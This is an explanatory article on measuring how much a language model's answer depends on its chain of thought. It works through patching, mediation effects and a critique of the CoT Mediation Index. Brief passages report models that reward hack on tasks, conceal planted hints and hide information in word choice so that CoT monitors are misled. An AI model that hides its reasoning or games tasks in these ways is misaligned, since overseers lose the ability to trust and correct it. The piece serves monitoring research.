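# Measuring how much a model's answer depends on its chain of thought, using paired interventions and controls

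## The question, and the causal ideas needed to answer it

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Some models write one when the user asks them to go step by step, while reasoning models are trained to write one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

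The model may have used those lines to get to 30, or it may have produced 30 without them. The transcript would look the same either way. To tell the two cases apart, researchers interfere with the reasoning, interfere equally with something else, and check whether the first affects the answer more than the second.

### Why people who monitor models care

A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system, often a second language model, that reads what a model writes while it works and flags signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for such monitors in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Models that cheat on a task often reveal it in their reasoning, sometimes with phrases as explicit as "Let's hack". The paper gives two reasons why the text might be informative. On a hard enough task, the model needs to write out some of its working to reach an answer. On easier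 tasks, it doesn't need the text but tends to write out its reasoning anyway, and further training could remove that tendency. We would expect the answer to depend on the CoT in the first case.

The question has become more pressing in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the decline to continue as models grow more capable. One of the two quantities they track is how much a model can do without a CoT. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for useful monitoring. The first, without which the other four hardly matter, is that the CoT exists and is necessary for complex reasoning.

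Researchers, like monitors, rely on the text. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on CoT, and in 217 of them a central claim depended on treating the CoT as an account of the model's internal computation.

### What a correct answer leaves open

The sides 5, 12 and 13 are among the most familiar in school geometry. A model trained on many examples of them may retrieve the answer, 30, from memory before it writes any reasoning. The chain would then be a correct derivation of an answer the model already had. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes the general point that even when every step of a chain agrees with the next, an observer cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact.

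Chains with mistakes in them can be more revealing. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a hypotenuse of 16, then adds a "hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The 13 did not come from the line that gave the hypotenuse as 16.

Comparing accuracy with and without a CoT also doesn't help much. Suppose a model scores 60% when it answers at once and 80% when it reasons first. The gain is an average over many questions, most of which the model may have got right either way, so it doesn't show what the text contributed to any particular answer. Extra text also gives the network more positions to compute in, whatever the words are. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), who devised the CoT Mediation Index, start from this gap between better scores and reliance on the text.

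Changing the chain helps show whether the answer depends on it. If we overwrite "13" with "15" and let the model finish, it will answer 32 if it adds up the numbers in the chain, or 30 if it works from the question or from memory. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge* bases its stronger definition of faithfulness on this kind of test, using an intermediate step that does not follow from the question.

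### Hidden states and how to patch them

Some experiments edit the written words in this way, while others edit numbers inside the network, called hidden states. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the network holds a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it. The models that Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested have between 24 and 40 layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer, so a text of 200 tokens in a model with 32 layers has a grid of 6,400 hidden states.

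Attention is the part of a layer that lets the vector at one position take in information from the vectors at earlier positions. The network turns the final layer's hidden state at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward through the text. It returns to the bottom layer only when the model writes a token, which then enters the network as input. Korbak and colleagues base their argument about necessity on this feature of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers can perform, it must pass through the written text at some point. The triangle problem is probably short enough for the model to solve without writing out any steps.

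The hidden state at the token "13" also holds more than the number 13. By the middle layers it may contain parts of the question or a first guess at the answer, and later positions may already have copied the 13 from it. So changing hidden states at CoT positions is a different intervention from editing the CoT's text, and the two can give different results on the same question.

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of a model with those from another run or source. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), the source run reasons step by step and the target run answers the same question immediately. The experimenters save one hidden state from the reasoning and use it to replace the state at the same layer and at the last position of the target prompt. The layers above then run as usual. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving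 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same kind of patch and explains why the result can be interpreted causally. The model and the target prompt don't change, and the model always picks its most probable next token, so any change in the answer must come from the patched state.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues patch in the opposite direction. They start with a run that has a CoT, overwrite the hidden states at the CoT positions with states from a run without one, and measure how much worse the answer gets.

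### Measuring the damage in nats

Counting right and wrong answers is a crude measure of damage, because a patch can cut the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.60 and still leave it the model's first choice. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues instead use the answer log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a reference answer, measured in nats. An answer with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and any less probable answer has a negative one. If the answer has several tokens, its log-probability is the sum of theirs.

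A drop of *d* nats multiplies the probability by e^(−*d*), whatever the probability was before:

| Drop in nats | Probability multiplied by | Starting from 0.80 | Starting from 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.792 | 0.0495 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.045 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |

A drop of 1 nat thus lowers an answer's probability by about 51 percentage points if it began at 0.80, and by about 3 if it began at 0.05. A drop of 0.01 nats is hard to notice in either case.

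### Two paths from question to answer

The question, the CoT and the answer form a causal graph with three nodes. One arrow runs from the question to the CoT, because the model writes the CoT in response to the question. A second runs from the CoT to the answer, and a third runs directly from the question to the answer. In an ordinary Transformer this direct path is always available, because the question is still in the context when the model answers and the model can attend to it. The CoT is a mediator in this graph, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome.

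*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats the direct path as a shortcut and requires faithful reasoning to influence the answer through the chain. This standard is strict because a model also uses the direct path when it goes back to the question to copy a name or check a unit, which hardly anyone would object to.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a much finer causal graph, which covers the network's whole computation and in which any component can be the mediator. In the work it surveys, an "indirect effect" is often the difference in output between a normal run and a run on the same input in which the experimenter has set one component to another value. Older definitions are stricter about where that other value comes from.

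Those definitions come from epidemiology. In 1992 James Robins and Sander Greenland formalised the idea of an effect that does not pass through a given intermediate variable, which they called the pure direct effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it with the part of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks that does not involve high blood pressure. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) renamed the pure direct effect the natural direct effect and defined a natural indirect effect to go with it.

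For a language model, let *x* be a plain multiple-choice question and *x′* the same question with an added remark in favour of option B. Let *c* be the CoT that the model writes after *x*, and *c′* the one it writes after *x′*. P(*x*, *c*) is the probability of answer B when the model has question *x* and chain *c* in front of it. An experimenter can pair either question with either chain, which gives four cells. The numbers here are invented:

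| | Chain *c* | Chain *c′* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question *x* | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Altered question *x′* | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The total effect is the change in P when we change the question and let the chain change with it: P(*x′*, *c′*) − P(*x*, *c*) = 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

The natural direct effect is the change in P when the question changes but the chain stays as it was under the plain question: P(*x′*, *c*) − P(*x*, *c*) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

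The natural indirect effect is the change in P when we keep the plain question but swap in the chain that the altered question produced: P(*x*, *c′*) − P(*x*, *c*) = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25.

### Why the parts need not add up

The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.45, but the total effect is 0.70. The remaining 0.25 is interaction, an effect that appears only when both the question and the chain change. Here the remark and the new chain reinforce each other, since the new chain raises the probability of B by 0.25 under the plain question and by 0.50, from 0.30 to 0.80, under the altered one.

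Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Going back from *x′* to *x* while the chain stays at *c′* lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.35, a direct effect of −0.45, so the total effect is 0.25 − (−0.45) = 0.70. In a linear system, the reverse change would have an equal and opposite direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total effect, but they may not in a neural network because it is not linear.

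Any single figure for "the share that goes through the CoT" therefore depends partly on the choice of definition and scale. In this example, the natural indirect effect is 36% of the total effect. Robins and Greenland also defined a total indirect effect, which includes the interaction; it is 0.50 here, or 71% of the total. In nats, the same four probabilities give a total effect of 2.08, a direct effect of 1.10 and an indirect effect of 1.25. The direct and indirect effects now add up to more than the total, and the interaction changes from +0.25 to −0.27.

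Interaction can also hide an effect completely. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. Treatment without aspirin does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the treated patient recovers. Something similar can happen with a chain that ends "so it is the second option". If we swap the order of the options in the question and let the model write a new chain, it gives the same correct answer as before. If we swap the options but keep the old chain, or keep the options but insert the new chain, a model that follows the chain gets the answer wrong. The total effect of the swap on whether the model answers correctly is zero, although the direct and indirect effects are both large.

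Natural effects are easier to measure in language models than in patients. As Pearl explains, following Robins and Greenland, measuring a natural effect in people would mean testing the same people both with and without treatment, which is seldom feasible. With a language model, an experimenter can run the same model as often as necessary and paste *c′* after *x*. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) used this approach. One of its questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. Each version has its own chain, and the experimenters pair each version of the question with each chain. If a model samples its words at random, *c* and *c′* are each only one of many chains it could have produced, so a reliable estimate needs several chains for each question.

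### Why there has to be a control

In the crossed cells, a model asked whether Poseidon resembles Vulcan is given a chain about Neptune, and it will have seen few texts like that in training. If the probability of its original answer falls, the cause may be the content of the new chain or just the mismatch between chain and question. Patching has the same problem in a worse form, because a vector from another run may be unlike anything that the layers above normally receive at that position. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note, as a limit of their method, that patching can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the mechanism under study.

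Meaningless interference can produce the result an experimenter hopes for. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails* took patches that had succeeded in LLaMA 3.1 8B and replaced each patched vector with one of the same length in a random direction. The patch still succeeded in 20.7% of cases, so the direction of the original vector was not needed for those patches.

A control estimates how much of the effect comes from interfering with the model at all. Suppose that patching 40 CoT positions lowers the answer's log-probability by 1.2 nats, and patching 40 positions elsewhere lowers it by 0.9. The CoT patch removes 70% of the answer's probability, but the comparison patch removes 59%. Only the difference of 0.3 nats can reasonably be linked to the CoT. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call their comparison patch a "placebo", and it serves the same purpose as one in a drug trial.

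The subtraction assumes that patching does about the same general harm at the control positions as in the CoT, which may not be true. If the control positions include the "12" in the triangle question, patching them removes a number the model needs. The control drop is then too large to represent general disturbance, and subtracting it can understate how much the answer depends on the CoT. If the control positions are mostly punctuation, the drop may be too small, and subtracting it can overstate that dependence.

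### Dependence is not the same as a truthful account

If interfering with the CoT does far more damage than a good control does, the answer depends on the CoT. Whether the CoT truthfully describes the model's computation is a separate question. Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful explanation: the individual steps must matter to the answer, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the text must be complete (it discloses the critical causes), and it must be sound (it follows correct standards of reasoning). Experiments that interfere with the CoT test the first two requirements, and can establish both without settling whether the text is complete.

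In one of the paper's examples, the triangle question comes with the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy that line into its last step and answer 32 without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues present this as a failure of dependence, because the written steps are not the real reason for the conclusion. But an experimenter might well find that changing the copied line back to 30 changes the answer too. The answer would then depend on the text, even though the text conceals where the 32 came from. Models often fail to mention such hints. In hint experiments that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

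Davies and Bearman describe two further cases in which a model needs its CoT but a reader learns little from it. In the first, the text is scaffolding, meaning that the model needs the computation that takes place while it writes, but the words do not reflect that computation. In the second, the model hides information in its choice or order of words, where an ordinary reader would not see it. In both cases, interfering with the CoT could severely damage the model's performance, and a monitor that took the text at face value would be misled.

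The opposite combination also occurs. A model may be able to cheat on an easy task without any written reasoning, yet still write "Let's hack" first. Altering that line might not change what the model does, because the model did not need it. A monitor that read the line would still have caught the cheating.

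## The CoT Mediation Index, step by step

The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) turns the comparison between a CoT patch and a control patch into a score from 0 to 1. The score is close to 1 if the CoT patch does nearly all the damage, and 0 if it does no more damage than the control patch. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues calculate a separate score for each question at every layer of the network.

### One question from start to finish

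The procedure needs two texts about the same question. In one pair, the question is (23 + 17) × 3. The with-CoT text follows the question with "Let's think step by step and compute carefully", the lines "23 + 17 = 40" and "40 * 3 = 120", and then "Final answer: 120". The no-CoT text goes straight from the question to "Final answer: 120".

In this set of prompts, the chain is supplied in the input rather than written by the model under test. The test therefore shows how the answer depends on a supplied chain, which may differ from how it depends on a chain the model wrote itself. Some of the chains are deliberately wrong. One goes from 9 + 8 = 18 to 18 × 2 = 38, and its reference answer is 38. The index is computed for whichever answer the text gives, right or wrong.

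Because the answer is already in the text, the model doesn't have to generate anything. It processes the whole text in one pass, and the experimenters read off the probability it gave to each answer token just before that token came. The algorithm is then:

1. Run the model on the no-CoT text and save the hidden states at every layer.
2. Run it on the with-CoT text and record the answer log-probability.
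3. Choose a layer and run the with-CoT text again. At that layer, overwrite the hidden states at the CoT positions with states saved in step 1. Let the layers above run as usual, and record the new answer log-probability.
4. Pick the same number of positions at random from outside the CoT and patch those instead, at the same layer. Do this with eight separate random draws and average the drops.
5. Calculate the index for that layer and move on to the next.

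Each layer takes nine patched runs, so a 32-layer model needs 288 patched runs for a single question, plus the two unpatched runs. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues say this amount of computation limited how many prompts and models they could test.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call this direction of patching, from a worse run into a better one, "noising". Noising tests whether the overwritten states are necessary for the behaviour. The opposite direction, "denoising", tests whether the patched states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

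### The two drops

At a given layer, the two quantities are:

CoT drop = max(0, log P(answer, no patch) − log P(answer, CoT positions patched))

Control drop = max(0, log P(answer, no patch) − log P(answer, control positions patched))

Both use the with-CoT text. If the answer has a log-probability of −0.20 before the CoT patch and −0.70 after it, the CoT drop is 0.50 nats. For the control drop, the experimenters apply the formula to each of the eight draws and average the results.

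The "max(0, …)" clips negative values to 0. If a control patch raises the log-probability from −0.20 to −0.15, it counts as a drop of 0, not −0.05. Clipping keeps the index between 0 and 1 but introduces a bias when the true effects are close to zero.

### From two drops to one index

The index for the layer follows from the two drops:

- If CoT drop + control drop is below 0.0001, CMI = 0.
- Otherwise, CMI = max(0, CoT drop − control drop) / max(CoT drop + control drop, 0.001).

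The subtraction removes the drop that patching would have caused anyway, as estimated at the control positions. The division puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers can compare layers and models whose drops differ greatly in size.

Both floors deal with tiny effects. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the index to zero when the two drops sum to less than 0.0001 nats, because they regard drops that small as mostly numerical noise and sampling variance. The other floor, 0.001, stops a very small denominator from inflating the ratio.

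Five invented pairs of drops show how the formula behaves:

| CoT drop | Control drop | Difference | Sum | CMI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.70 (0.78 without the floor) |
| 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00009 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same index, although the drops in the second are a hundred times smaller. In the first, the CoT patch removes 39% of the answer's probability. In the second, it removes 0.5%, which would lower a probability of 0.800 to 0.796. The third row has the largest difference in the table but the lowest nonzero index, because the control patch also greatly reduces the answer's probability.

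The index therefore measures how specific the damage is to the CoT, not how large it is. Above the floors, it depends only on the ratio of the two drops. If the CoT drop is *k* times the control drop, the index is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is 0.33 for *k* = 2, 0.50 for *k* = 3, and 0.80 for *k* = 9.

Size does matter when the sum lies between 0.0001 and 0.001, because the denominator is then fixed at 0.001 and the index shrinks along with the difference. The fourth row is in this range, but its score of 0.70 is still higher than the first row's, even though the CoT patch does hundreds of times more damage in the first row.

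The lower floor can also affect the shape of a profile. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers, has its positive scores in the late layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that weak effects in its early layers may have fallen below the floor and been set to zero.

A more common way to scale a patching effect preserves information about its size. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the effect of a patch by the full gap between the clean and corrupted runs. In the direction of patching used there, 1 means that the patch fully restored performance, and 0 means that it restored none. We could likewise divide the CoT drop by everything the chain adds to the answer's log-probability. If the chain adds 2 nats, a drop of 0.50 removes 25% of its benefit and a drop of 0.005 removes 0.25%. The CMI would be 0.67 in both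 cases if the control drop were a fifth of the CoT drop. However, the scaled drop is undefined when the chain adds nothing, because the gap is then zero.

### When the model is nearly certain

Log-probability cannot exceed zero, and near zero it hardly responds to changes inside the network, an effect Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation. Networks produce raw scores called logits, which a final step turns into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the right one leads by 10 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.99995. A patch that cuts the lead to 7 lowers the log-probability by only 0.0009 nats. The same cut of 3 logits from a lead of 1 would lower it by 1.81 nats.

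The arithmetic prompts may well be saturated, because "40 * 3 = 120" comes directly before "Final answer: 120" and the model only has to copy the number. A small drop would then be weak evidence that the patch did little inside the network.

Log-probability also doesn't distinguish a patch that makes "120" in particular less likely from one that makes the model less likely to write any number there. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong one, which cancels out anything that raises or lowers both equally. But a patch that breaks the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit and look like an improvement.

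### Bypass

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues define bypass as 1 − CMI. The five rows of the table have bypass values of 0.33, 0.33, 0.86, 0.30 and 1.

A bypass of 1 can have very different causes, although the word "bypass" suggests that the model's computation went around the chain. In the last row, neither patch had any real effect on the answer, which could happen if the model has the answer from memory. Two drops of 2.0 nats would also give a bypass of 1, but each patch would then have removed 86% of the answer's probability. That could happen if the model breaks wherever it is patched. Readers need to see the drops to tell these cases apart, so a table that lists only CMI or bypass is not enough.

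### Matching positions when one text is shorter

Step 3 of the algorithm leaves open which saved state goes where. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues copy between equal positions in the same layer, so the state of the 20th token in the no-CoT run replaces the state of the 20th token in the with-CoT run. Suppose that the question about (23 + 17) × 3 has 16 tokens, the chain 30 and the answer line 6. The two texts then line up like this:

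| Positions | With-CoT text | No-CoT text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | Question | The same question |
| 17–22 | Start of the CoT | "Final answer: 120" |
| 23–46 | Rest of the CoT | Nothing |
| 47–52 | "Final answer: 120" | Nothing |

Only 6 of the 30 CoT positions have a counterpart in the shorter text, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give no rule for the other 24. A program could leave them unpatched, which would patch only a fifth of the chain and might leave the lines of arithmetic intact. It could also reuse the last available state, or lengthen the shorter text with filler. Each choice is a different intervention and would probably give a different CoT drop.

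The 6 positions that do have partners are also a problem, because their partners are the tokens of "Final answer: 120", whose hidden states may encode the answer. If they do, the patch would replace the beginning of the chain with the answer, and the answer's probability might not fall at all.

Other researchers try to avoid such mismatches. Zhang and Nanda swap words for related ones with the same number of tokens. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) study how models handle damaged prompts. In their pretrained models, they patch only where the damage leaves the tokens aligned, so they leave out prompts with deleted words or inserted sentences.

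Where lengths must differ, one solution is to match tokens by content. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) adds *m* learned vectors to the start of one version of each prompt, which pushes every original token *m* places along. It therefore matches token *i* of the ordinary prompt with position *i* + *m* of the longer one, and never patches the added vectors. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the fixed section headings in its prompts as anchors and interpolates between them, so a token halfway through a section of 10 tokens corresponds to one halfway through the same section when it has 20.

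Both methods could match the question and the answer line across the CoT and no-CoT texts, but they couldn't match the chain, because the no-CoT text has no corresponding section to interpolate across.

Padding the no-CoT text would give it a state for every CoT position. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), which studies smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, equalises the lengths of two prompts by adding the model's padding token at the start of each segment. Padding can change a model's output, so the experimenters discard any sample whose absolute logit difference exceeds 5 afterwards. If the no-CoT text were padded this way, the patch would replace the states for the reasoning with states for padding, which rarely appears in the middle of a model's input.

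Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They list tokenisation and CoT length among the reasons profiles differ between models, since both change which positions the patch covers.

### What the control positions hold

The comparison patch is a position control. It takes its states from the same no-CoT run and changes only the positions where they are inserted. How well it estimates the general harm of patching depends on what is at those positions.

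In the example, both texts begin with the same question, which fills 16 of the 22 positions outside the CoT. Information moves only forward through the text, as the equations in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* show, so the hidden states for the question are the same in both runs, apart from rounding error. Copying them from one run to the other therefore changes nothing. Nanda similarly points out in *Attribution Patching* that when two sentences differ in one name, the tokens before that name cannot matter because they are the same in both.

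Patching the "12" in the triangle question would therefore leave the number intact under this procedure. Patching would remove the number only if the patch came from a text with a different opening, or if the experimenters used random vectors.

A shared opening makes the control drop too small. Suppose that patching any 30 positions does 0.30 nats of general harm and that the CoT drop is 0.50 nats. The index should be 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. If patching three-quarters of the control positions has no effect and the harm shrinks in proportion, the measured control drop is 0.075 nats and the index rises to 0.425/0.575 = 0.74.

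If the equal-position rule were applied literally to this layout, the control drop would always be zero, because patching positions 1–16 does nothing and positions 47–52 have no partner to copy from. The index would then be 1 wherever the CoT drop reached 0.001. But Sathyanarayanan and colleagues mention large control drops as a possible source of confusion, so presumably their program fills in the missing states somehow, or some of their other prompts have a different layout.

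If it does fill them in, the control patch can land on the answer line. The token just before the answer matters far more than the others on that line, because the model predicts the answer from it. Overwriting that token can ruin the prediction regardless of how the model reached the answer, so the resulting control drop would be a poor measure of the harm from patching an ordinary position.

The two patches should also be the same size, which isn't possible when the CoT is longer than everything else. Suppose the CoT patch covers 30 positions and only 22 others are available for the control. If a program used all 22 each time, its eight draws would be identical and averaging them would achieve nothing. If it allowed repeats, it would cover even fewer distinct positions. In both cases the control patch is smaller than the CoT patch, and the index will tend to come out too high. This would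 be the normal case for reasoning models, which can write thousands of tokens in reply to a fifty-token question.

Even when the two patches are the same size, the CoT patch covers one unbroken block, while the random control positions are often scattered among intact neighbours that may hold copies of the same information. A closer match would be a block of irrelevant text, the same length as the chain, placed between the question and the answer line.

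### Why a late layer can score zero

A CoT can determine the answer and still have an index of zero at many layers. Suppose the model copies "120" from the chain to the colon after "Final answer" at layer 12 of 32. A patch at layer 5 overwrites the chain before the number is copied, so the answer changes. A patch at layer 20 overwrites the same positions after the copying, so the answer stays the same and the index for that layer is zero.

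Sathyanarayanan and colleagues note in their introduction that a low score means "no remaining CoT-position mediation" at that layer, which does not necessarily indicate a complete bypass.

Patching experiments have traced such movements directly. Nanda's example uses the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the answer to "John". Nanda copied states from the original sentence into the altered sentence, one position and layer at a time. In the early layers, patching at the changed name restored the answer "Mary". Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token of the sentence without passing through any token in between.

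Garg and Beck found a similar shift on a larger scale. They damaged some numbers in arithmetic sequences and then copied in states from the undamaged versions. In a 10-layer model they had trained, patching a damaged position at the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer the order had reversed, and patching the damaged positions had almost no effect. In the late layers, nearly all of the effect came from patching the position where the model predicts the next number. Pretrained language models showed the same overall pattern, although the depth of the reversal varied with the task.

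This shift can affect the index in two ways. As information leaves the CoT, the CoT drop shrinks. If the control patch can reach the position before the answer, the control drop also grows with depth, because the answer depends increasingly on that position. Patching the last layer's output at the CoT positions cannot change the answer, since no later layer uses those states.

The layer at which a model reads its chain also affects any average of the index over layers. For example, a 32-layer model that depends heavily on its chain but reads it at layer 12 could have an index of 0.67 in the first 12 layers and zero in the other 20, which gives a mean of 0.25. A model that depended on its chain equally strongly but read it at layer 24 would have an index of 0.67 in the first 24 layers and a mean of 0.50.

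An early patch removes the chain before any other position has read it, so it should usually do at least as much harm as a late one. We would therefore expect a profile with high scores in the early layers and a decline towards zero. Scores that are zero early and positive late, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, are harder to explain. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that smaller models don't use the chain until their last layers, but an early patch should disrupt what those layers read too. Some of the zeros may come from the floor, or from an early patch that carries in the answer from the no-CoT text.

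An index of zero in every layer is stronger evidence of bypass than a zero in one late layer, because it includes the layers where the chain had not yet been read. It still shows only that the chain was unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the output, so noising one has no effect. A model that can get 120 from either the chain or the question would behave the same way, and its index could be zero even if it normally used the chain. Networks also make up for damage. In one case Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other components replaced about 70% of a disabled component's contribution, so the visible effect was only about 30% of it.

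### The first version of the paper

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore submitted their first version on 3 February 2026 under the title *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, with "causal bypass" in the subtitle. Its abstract reported an index of about zero in cases of bypass and up to 0.56 on some logic problems. It also mentioned task-dependent "reasoning windows", which are small groups of layers with positive scores.

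The version listed for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Bypassing the Rationale*. In its abstract, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues focus on differences between models. They compare model families and sizes, report that models tuned for reasoning tend to score higher, and recommend the method as an audit.

The new title fits the method better, because "don't matter" is a claim about the whole computation and a low index supports only a claim about patches to certain positions at certain layers. The stronger reading still appears in an appendix on questions about common misconceptions, where Sathyanarayanan and colleagues take bypass scores of 1 to mean that the answer is "functionally independent" of the hidden states in the CoT. Their own warning about late layers and the possibility of a second route to the answer are reasons to prefer the cautious wording of their introduction.

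## What the index showed on eleven models

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues calculated the index for eleven open models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning from background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The mean scores across layers and questions were low, ranging from 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. Two smaller experiments used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

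Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that the influence of a CoT is usually concentrated in a few layers and doesn't rise steadily with model size. They also report that models trained for reasoning depend on the CoT more than larger models without that training, and that mixture-of-experts models spread its influence over more layers. How far these findings hold depends on what text the models were processing.

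### Reasoning that the models did not write

In the StrategyQA prompts, the text between the question and the reference answer comes from the dataset and consists of facts, a breakdown of the question into smaller questions, and evidence. For the Aristotle question, that might be the dates of his life, the decade in which laptops appeared, and the smaller question of which came first.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe bypass as occurring when models "generate plausible CoT" but hardly rely on it. The models in this experiment, however, generated nothing. Another part of the project asks a model to write out its reasoning, but the aim there is to search the text for signs of manipulation.

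The StrategyQA scores therefore measure how much the answer depends on background facts that someone else supplied, which is closer to a test of reading than of reasoning. A score near zero could mean that the model already knew the answers, such as that Aristotle had no laptop, or that it was too weak to combine the facts, so they never affected its answers.

Comparing accuracy with and without the supplied text would help separate these cases. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues mention that comparison in their method section but report no accuracies. Their conclusion that better scores with a CoT do not guarantee reliance on it may well be right, but they don't show that a CoT improved these models' scores.

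### Most of the scores are zero

With 20 questions, a 32-layer model has 640 scores. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give the mean and the percentage of layers with a score above zero. From these we can work out how many scores were above zero and how high they were on average:

| Model | Mean CMI | Scores above zero | Average of those scores | Layers with a mean above zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
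| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 173 of 640 | 0.46 | 32 of 32 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 81 of 640 | 0.65 | 20 of 32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 46 of 560 | 0.68 | 11 of 28 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 37 of 720 | 0.88 | 20 of 36 |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 14 of 720 | 0.70 | 3 of 36 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 17 of 640 | 0.40 | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 17 of 640 | 0.40 | 3 of 32 |
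| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 6 of 480 | 0.74 | 2 of 24 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 6 of 800 | 0.87 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 1 of 720 | about 1 | 1 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | 0 of 720 | – | 0 of 36 |

The low means average many zeros and a few high scores. The whole result for Qwen3-8B comes from one question at one layer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the order of the lower rows could easily change with different questions. If one more question had produced four scores at phi-4's usual level, its mean would have risen from 0.0065 to about 0.011, slightly above phi-2's.

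Even the higher rows may depend on only a few questions, because neighbouring layers hold similar states and their scores tend to rise together. As few as five of the 20 questions could account for all 81 of Phi-4-mini-reasoning's positive scores.

The mix of zeros and high scores could also come from control patches that copy identical states and so change nothing. The results table gives only the index, not the drops that would show whether this happened.

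The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the active layers, 29 to 31. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-0.6B has only 28 layers, so its row must be wrong. The reported share of active layers, 2.66%, matches 17 out of 640 but no whole number out of 560 (20 questions times 28 layers). Someone probably copied the phi-2 row by mistake, which leaves ten models with usable results.

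The error also affects the main text, where Sathyanarayanan and colleagues give Qwen3-0.6B as their example of a model that uses the CoT in its late layers. They contrast it with DialoGPT-large, which has positive scores only in its first three layers. The late-layer profile they attribute to Qwen3-0.6B may belong to phi-2.

### Is the influence confined to a few layers?

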